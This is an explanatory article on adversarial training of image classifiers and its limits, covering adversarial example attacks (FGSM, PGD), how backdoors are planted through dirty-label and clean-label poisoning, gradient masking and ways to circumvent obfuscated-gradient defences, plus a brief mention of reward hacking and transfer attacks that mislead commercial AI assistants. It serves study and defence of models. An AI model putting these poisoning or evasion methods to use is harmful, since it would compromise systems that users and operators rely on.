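# Adversarial training against adversarial examples, and its limits when attacks interact

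## Adversarial examples, poisoned models and the question of how they interact

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a program searches for small changes to the inputs that cause the current model to make mistakes, then trains the model on the changed inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can misclassify an image after a change too slight for a person to notice. Other attackers tamper with the training data or the model itself. It is less clear how well a defence against altered inputs works when someone has also tampered with the model.

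### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A neural network classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the usual description of what happens in between. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by a table of weights, adds some constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ:

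aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures the network's error, where θ stands for all the weights and constants and y for the correct label. The loss is low when the network gives y a high probability. Training adjusts θ to make the total loss over the training set small, using the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves every weight slightly against its slope, takes another batch of examples, and repeats.

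An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel instead, written ∇ₓL. Moving the pixels along those slopes increases the loss.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a search for the most damaging change δ:

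maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

The perturbation set S contains all the changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually contains every change whose size, measured in a chosen norm, is below the perturbation budget ε. Adversarial training adds an outer optimisation, which chooses weights that keep the maximum loss over S low.

If an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), the change is (3, −4, 0). Its L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. Its L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its L1 norm is the sum of the changes without their signs, 7. The choice of norm matters because each allows different attacks. An L∞ limit of 4 lets the attacker change all three pixels by 4, which gives an L1 norm of 12. An L1 limit of 12 allows that too, but it also lets the attacker change a single pixel by 12, which the L∞ limit forbids. *Wild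 Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, reports that in real images L2 and L∞ attacks tend to change all the pixels slightly and give a faint blur, while L1 attacks change a few pixels a lot and look like salt-and-pepper noise.

These norms are convenient but imperfect stand-ins for what matters, which is whether a person would still see the same thing. Mądry and colleagues themselves call for better notions of perceptual similarity.

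The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the cheapest common way of searching an L∞ set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker uses only the sign of each slope. If the slopes for the three pixels are (0.2, −0.7, 0.01) and ε is 4, the attacker adds (4, −4, 4), so even the third pixel, which has almost no influence, changes by the full 4.

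Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks are vulnerable to small changes in an image because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The output moves by 3εm with three pixels and by 784εm with the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, even though each pixel shifts by the same amount. This arithmetic is sound for linear models, but extending it to neural networks is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the hypothesis and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. If the loss surface bends along the way, the slope measured at the starting point soon becomes inaccurate.

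Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the slopes afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. In the three-pixel image with an L∞ budget of 4, the projection would move a first pixel of 105 back to 104.

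### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data or the weights before the model is in use, so that it misbehaves later. Some poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general, which a user can notice by testing the model. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not need to modify when the model is in use.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Gu and colleagues built one into a classifier of US street signs. One of their triggers was a yellow Post-it note, which caused the network to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network's accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%. After the researchers retrained the network to classify Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

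In a basic backdoor attack, the attacker picks some training images, stamps the trigger on them, changes their labels to the target label, and puts them back. This is called dirty-label poisoning, but a stop sign labeled "speed limit" looks wrong to anybody who checks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily such a check can succeed. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, then ranked the whole set by loss under a separate classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples. The 300 or so images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

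In clean-label poisoning, the altered images keep their correct labels. To plant a backdoor with the target label "bird", the attacker would stamp the trigger only on pictures of birds. Turner and colleagues found that when they added only the trigger, the attack exceeded 50% success for just one class, even with a quarter of the images in the target class poisoned. A network that can already recognise the birds can classify these images without learning the trigger. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise, for instance by running PGD on each picture before adding the trigger, so that the trigger became easier to learn. They computed these perturbations on adversarially trained models, so the poisoning attack used both a technique for attacking inputs and models hardened against that technique. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks generally need more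 poisoned data than attacks that change the labels, and still succeed less often.

### What the attacker controls, and how to measure success

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system including its weights, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and see the outputs. The table below shows what attackers can control rather than what they know, and draws on the attacker capabilities in a taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

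| Attack | Input at use | Training data | Weights | Queries to the finished model | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Alters it | No control | No control, but reads them in a white-box attack | Needed in many black-box attacks | After training |
| Targeted data poisoning | Leaves it alone | Alters inputs, and also labels if dirty-label | No direct control | Not needed | Before or during training |
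| Backdoor through data | Adds the trigger | Alters inputs, and also labels if dirty-label | No direct control | Not needed | Training, then use |
| Backdoor through a supplied model | Adds the trigger | Controls it during the malicious training | Sets them | Not needed | Before delivery, then use |
| Privacy attack or model theft by query | Chooses what to send | No control | No control | Essential | After training |

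The last row covers attackers who want information. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) describes the two main cases: membership inference, which works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and model extraction, which uses a model's outputs to train a copy of it.

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to act during both training and use. The second step is easy because, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning*, the attacker already knows the trigger and only has to apply it, whereas an adversarial example usually requires a new optimisation against the model, using gradients or repeated queries.

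The experiments repeatedly use three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better search of the same perturbation set may find errors that a weaker one missed, so the attack has to be stated, and any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For backdoors, Turner and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "bird", 100 of 1,000 test images are birds, and the trigger makes the model label 810 of the other 900 "bird", the rate is 90%. A backdoor attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because a user who sees poor clean accuracy will probably reject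 the model.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Attacks of this sort are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed the same soon after. NIST traces the field further back, to theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988.

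An episode from 2013 shows a pattern that has often recurred, in which a classifier seems robust because the attack used to test it is too weak. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the classifier was non-linear. They suspected that non-linearity gave protection. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, showed that it did not. Its attack, essentially PGD, followed the gradient of the classifier's score and projected the sample back whenever it strayed beyond the permitted distance. This attack evaded both non-linear classifiers and neural networks. Biggio and Roli later explained that the earlier attack suited linear classifiers and was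 too simple to test non-linear ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon while studying how deep networks represent images, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Networks still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while far smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

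Szegedy and colleagues also mixed such examples into training, but their search was too slow for wide use. FGSM was fast enough to make the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on clean images and FGSM examples together, generating new examples as the weights changed. The classifier's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because this test used the same attack as the training, it did not show how the classifier would perform against a stronger one.

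### The objection of Pang and colleagues

By the end of the 2010s there were two large bodies of work, one on altered inputs and one on tampered models. In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), presented at a computer security conference in November 2020, Pang, Shen and colleagues objected that researchers had studied the two attack vectors in parallel while "little is known about their fundamental connections". They added that existing defences against adversarial inputs, among which they include adversarial training, are "often penetrated or circumvented by even stronger attacks".

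These are separate complaints, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The complaint about stronger attacks, or the arms-race claim, concerns a single attack vector. The attacker still alters the input within the same limits but searches better, as happened with the PDF detector. A defender can respond by training and testing against a better search. The claim has held up as a description of the field. In 2025, NIST still described a history of defences that look good under weak attacks and then fail against more powerful ones. But in the same passage it named adversarial training among the most promising approaches, so the record of defences in general does not establish how well adversarial training holds up.

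The interaction claim concerns what happens when attack vectors combine. In the formula from Mądry and colleagues, S contains changes to the input, and θ is whatever the training produced. A model could resist every change in S and still carry a backdoor whose trigger lies outside S, and more searching inside S would not reveal it. Gu and colleagues expected something like this in 2017. They thought backdoors would remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial inputs, because networks normally recognise particular features of an input and treat them specially.

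That argument shows only that the two problems need two defences. Pang and colleagues go further and argue that the two attack vectors reinforce each other, so an attacker who optimises the input and the model together gains more than the separate attacks would suggest. Defences may also affect risks they were not meant to address. Duddu and colleagues call these effects "unintended interactions", where a defence against one attack may leave a model more or less exposed to another.

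The complaint about parallel research is a little overstated. Backdoors already used both vectors, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge when they describe a trigger as one fixed perturbation applied to every input, and Turner and colleagues were using adversarial perturbations to make poisoned data at about the same time. The field mostly lacked measurement. Testing the interaction claim requires experiments that vary both sides at once, for example by running adversarial training on poisoned data or by altering a model and its inputs together, and compare the damage with what each attack does alone.

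## How adversarial training makes a network more resistant

The effect of adversarial training on other attacks depends on what it changes inside a network, and this is easiest to see with the attack it was designed for. Mądry and colleagues combined the attacker's search and the defender's training in one formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

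The part in brackets is the attacker's search, and training minimises its average result. The formula covers every change in S, whereas earlier defences mostly addressed particular known attacks. If the average came close to zero, hardly any allowed change could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack that approximates it.

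### One pass of the training loop

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry's group let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One pass goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random point in the perturbation set and runs the inner attack from there, taking seven PGD steps of size 2 with the weights held fixed.
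3. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original, correct labels.
4. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and updates them.

Adversarial training alters the training images to fool the network, a step that ordinary training skips. After updating the network's weights, the program discards the altered images because it aimed them at the old weights. When the same photograph comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point.

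A seven-step search over thousands of pixel values could miss changes that raise the loss much more. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

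### A linear classifier by hand

Suppose a classifier has three weights, w = (2, −1, 0.5). Its score is the weighted sum of the input values, and it answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input is x = (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), the correct label is +1, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.3.

The score is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the classifier is right. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full 0.3 against the sign of its weight. The change is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which gives the altered input x′ = (0, 0.1, 0.1). The score falls to 0 − 0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the classifier is now wrong.

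Each value costs the classifier 0.3 times the size of its weight, and together they cost 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05. For any linear classifier and an input with label +1:

worst-case score = w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights.

The update uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)). Its gradient with respect to the weights is −x′/(1 + e^score), which at a score of −0.05 is about −0.51 × (0, 0.1, 0.1). With a step size of 10, which is much larger than usual but convenient here, the new weights are about (2, −0.49, 1.01). The clean score rises to 1.10 and the worst-case score to about +0.05, so no allowed change to this input causes a misclassification any more.

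The L1 norm is still 3.5, so the attacker can still take 1.05 off the score. The improvement came from moving weight between inputs. The attacker could flip the sign of the second value, from −0.2 to +0.1, and the update halved its weight. The third value stayed positive even under attack, and its weight doubled.

An ordinary update on the unaltered input, with the same step size, would have given weights of about (2.81, −1.54, 1.58) and raised the clean score to 1.78. But it would also have raised the L1 norm of the weights to 5.92, which would have let the attacker reduce the score to 0.004 in the worst case.

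Dividing the clean score by the L1 norm gives the smallest L∞ change that reaches the decision boundary, where the answer flips. That distance was initially 0.286, within the attacker's budget of 0.3. The adversarial update increased it to 0.315, and the ordinary update would have increased it to 0.301.

### Why the gradient at the worst-case input works, and when it does not

The adversarial update treated x′ as an ordinary training example, although the worst alteration depends on the weights and may change when they do. This does no harm in the linear case. The gradient of the loss at the worst-case score, w·x − ε‖w‖₁, is −(x − ε·sign(w))/(1 + e^score). Since x − ε·sign(w) is x′, this is the same gradient the update used.

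Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in 1967 in a book on allocating weapons, extends this to other functions. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over S. If L has a continuous gradient in θ, S is closed and bounded, and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights may slightly move the worst δ. But near its maximum, the loss barely changes with small shifts in δ, so the program can ignore this movement to a first approximation.

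Deep networks break the conditions on both the loss and the maximum. Many of their units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only approximate maxima, but they argue that the gradient is still correct for a smaller set of perturbations in which the point found is the worst, so training makes progress against a somewhat weaker attacker. This argument is reasonable but does not guarantee progress. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a point that is not the true maximum gives a zero gradient, so training stops. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its practical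 success.

A different problem arises when several changes to an input are equally damaging. Mądry's group derived a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and Mądry's group inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for smooth functions, but the maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

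Suppose a network has two weights, and two equally damaging changes to an input have loss gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). If training uses only the first gradient and moves the weights by (−0.3, −0.1), the loss on the first change falls by 1.0 but the loss on the second rises by 0.2, which raises the worst-case loss. Adding a quarter of the first gradient to three quarters of the second gives (0, 1), and moving the weights in the opposite direction lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that works this way. It looks for the best combination of the gradients from several adversarial examples, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

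Near-ties are plausible in real networks, since PGD found many separate maxima with similar losses. The new method, which corrects the mathematics, increased robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

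Training may also fail to settle. In the hand-worked example, a second update brings the weights to about (2, 0, 1.5) and the worst-case score to +0.15. A third raises the second weight to +0.46, because the program is still training on an input whose second value the attacker had raised. The attacker now lowers that value, and the worst-case score drops to −0.03. The fourth update swings the second weight back to −2.08. Smaller steps would reduce the swings. But Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, if attacker and defender take turns making their best response to each other. The same game has a unique equilibrium, which is robust, but the alternating procedure may not reach it.

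### What changes in a deep network

For very small changes, a deep network's loss is close to linear in the pixels, and the arithmetic of the hand-worked example carries over:

worst-case loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

Adversarial training penalises steep slopes in the loss around each training image. Even where the loss is flat at the image itself, an inner attack with several steps finds steep slopes a short way off, so training has to flatten the surrounding region too. Consistent with this, PGD reached much lower losses on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

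Adversarial training also moves the decision boundary further from the images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured the average change needed to give a CIFAR-10 image the features the network associates with another class. Adversarial training raised the L∞ size of that change from about 3 to 13 on the 0–255 scale.

Mądry and colleagues examined how the weights of a small network made it resistant after they had adversarially trained it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its first layer had 32 filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image, but it used only three. Each of these had a single non-zero weight, so it compared one pixel's brightness with a threshold. A dark pixel well below the threshold gives zero even if the attacker has brightened it slightly. When the researchers built similar features into a network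 by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so the thresholds were evidently only part of what the trained network had learned.

### Non-robust features

In the hand-worked example, adversarial training shifted weight away from a value that the attacker could reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that something similar happens in deep networks and explains much of why adversarial examples exist.

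They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes each input by the allowed δ that makes y·f(x + δ) smallest. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training does not select against non-robust features, since they help with clean accuracy as much as any others.

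The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network classified it as some other class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set contains dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats and frogs.

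With randomly chosen target classes, some visible features might have been correlated with the new labels. In a second version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these new images gave a network with some robustness. When they built the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had almost none.

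On this account, adversarial training acts as a prior, a built-in preference for some features over others. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points, with opposite means. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the mean divided by the variance, so it relies heavily on directions in which the points hardly vary. When they trained against a small L2 attack, the learned means stayed the same, but a variance of v became

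v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the perturbation budget. With 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137 and a variance of 1 becomes 1.19. The classifier reduces its reliance on the first direction almost fourteenfold, and on the second by only a sixth.

### Bugs as well as features

Crawford and colleagues replicated the relabelling result in 2026, getting 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical data. It is less clear how much the account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas's group tested usefulness only for networks that learn to classify labelled images, and argues that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

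A more direct difficulty is that some adversarial examples seem to involve no useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some in 2019 by attacking one network while requiring separately trained copies to stay correct. When Crawford and colleagues relabelled examples of this kind and trained on them, accuracy on real images was 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. They call such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a single network.

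To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. If an attack on the first network also changes the copies' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered features of the data. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the attack has exploited a bug. Exploiting bugs took smaller perturbations. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 3, about 40% of successful attacks moved the copies' outputs less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. With a budget of 8, only 0.2% did. The method assumes that the copies learn much the same features, and the researchers expect a continuum rather than two separate kinds.

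Bugs occur in sharp dips of the loss, and a training method that flattens the loss with respect to the weights removed many of them. However, the distance needed to change features stayed at about 3, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training increased that distance and also protected against bugs at small budgets, so it seems to do more than was described in the 2019 account.

Crawford and colleagues also found that training on images "robustified" once beforehand gives only limited robustness. Their network classified 42.2% of test images correctly under attack with a budget of 3, but only 2.0% with a budget of 8. At the larger budget, an adversarially trained network, which is attacked throughout its training, classified 61.6% correctly. The attacks that fooled the network trained on robustified images mostly used features rather than bugs. Through ordinary training, it had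 apparently learned new non-robust features even from images designed to exclude them.

### Superposition

Another possible cause of adversarial vulnerability is the way networks store features. A layer with 100 units can represent more than 100 features if it gives them directions that are not all at right angles to one another, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it add up across many features. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.02, the target rises by 0.2, even though each feature contributes only 0.002.

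*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability rose with superposition in small artificial networks, but drew no firm conclusion about how far this explained adversarial examples in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on an artificial task where they could compute the correct answer after any perturbation. When they forced the network to represent its classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, PGD's perturbations closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

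This shows that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of attacks well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Normal networks have far more than ten dimensions for ten classes. However, a strong penalty on large weights, which made a network use fewer of its dimensions, brought the correlation back up to 0.79.

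Stevinson's group left the effect of adversarial training for later work, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) examined it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks.

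Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for the smaller errors, but one possibility is that adversarial training confines the activations to fewer dimensions. That would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes, so the claim in their title goes further than their evidence.

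The feature and superposition accounts are partly compatible. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's brittleness to the data and the perturbation set. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, a defender could in principle keep a useful feature and store it more safely, but if the weakness is in the data, the network has to give the feature up.

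### TRADES

The min-max objective looks only at the altered image. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a widely used alternative, TRADES, which treats accuracy and stability separately:

minimise over θ: the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. Its inner attack does not use the label. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

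Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The original objective assigns both networks the same loss, because it uses only the probability under attack. TRADES adds the clean loss to β times the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. A has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, and B has 0.357 and 0.022. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 for A and 0.38 for B, so training favors A, which is more accurate on clean images. With β = 6, the totals are 1.46 and 0.49, so it favors B, whose prediction changes less under attack.

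Later variants change other parts of the procedure but still build on the min-max problem. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) mention training on extra images from generative models and perturbing the weights as well as the inputs. Their own method adds a penalty on correlations between weights.

### How much robustness it buys

Mądry and colleagues reported these results in 2017 for the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, with an L∞ budget of 8:

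| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, with 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Robust accuracy under the strongest of these attacks rose from almost zero to nearly 50%, while clean accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. The network's accuracy was also four points lower when the attack used 20 steps instead of the seven used in training. When the attacker had no access to the network and had to prepare the images on an ordinary one, accuracy was 86.0%, so adversarial training was almost a complete defence.

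On MNIST, a much easier task, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, even though the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range.

The protection fades quickly beyond the budget used in training. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 87.8%. Its robust accuracy was 61.6% with a budget of 8, 14.2% with 16 and 1.4% with 32. The 61.6% is not comparable with the 45.8% from 2017, because the 2026 attack tried to push each image into one chosen class, which is harder than causing any error.

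## When the attack used in training is too weak

A low training loss means a robust network only if the attack used in training comes close to the worst case. But the attack relies on the network's gradients, which change during training, so training can lower the loss simply by weakening the attack.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of network that both reach a low loss when the inner attack takes a single step. One resists every allowed change. The other has a loss surface that bends sharply near each training image, so the slope at the image poorly predicts the loss further away.

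Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 8, and the loss on the original image is 0.2. Brightening the pixel lowers the loss slightly at first, then raises it to 3 at +8. Darkening it slowly raises the loss to 0.3 at −8. FGSM uses the slope at the original image, so it darkens the pixel by 8 and reaches a loss of only 0.3. An attacker who starts at +4 and uses the slope there will continue to +8 and reach a loss of 3. Researchers call it gradient masking when a damaging change exists but the gradient at the original image does not lead to it.

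Alexey Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They trained it against a single-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The network misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack was computed from its own weights, not much more than the 22.0% it got wrong without any attack. When Tramèr's group tested it on images made by running the same attack on other networks, the error rate rose to about 36%. An attacker who can read the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot, so the lower error rate must have come from a failure of the attack.

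Tramèr and colleagues also added a random move of half the budget before the single step, which raised the error rate to 64.8%. An attack with two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the network's own gradient. The gradients were larger on average than in an ordinary network, but they pointed in the wrong direction. The researchers compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

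To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the adversarial examples from other networks that were already trained and fixed, so the new network could not influence their gradients. When they tested a larger classifier with 20 attacks prepared on networks not used in its training, the worst attack caused 27.0% errors, compared with 34.5% after the usual single-step training. Against attackers who could read the weights, the new method did no better than the old one. Transferred attacks also improved, and by 2020 the best of them had cut the classifier's accuracy to 22%. In a note added that year, Tramèr and colleagues said that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their results. Transfer remains a practical threat. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used plain PGD on public image models to mislead commercial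 AI assistants whose weights they had never seen.

### Defences that hide their gradients

Single-step training masks gradients unintentionally, while other defences do so deliberately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to circumvent the three main kinds of gradient masking.

Some defences pass the image through a step that has no useful gradient. For example, if every pixel is rounded to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output the same, so the measured gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's answer but leave it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. Other defences alter the image at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw, and the attacker averages over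 many draws. A third group runs the image through a network repeatedly, which makes gradients shrink almost to zero or become extremely large. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The network from Mądry's group still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8, about what the group had reported. So when Pang and colleagues made the arms-race claim, multi-step adversarial training was already an exception to it.

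Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Attackers who cannot read the weights do better than those who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

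Many researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had said that their list might be incomplete.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

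Researchers needed a common test that did not depend on how hard each team tried to break its own defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein supplied one in 2020 with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One raises the usual loss, and the other raises the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one. The third looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradients, so it can detect some cases of gradient masking.

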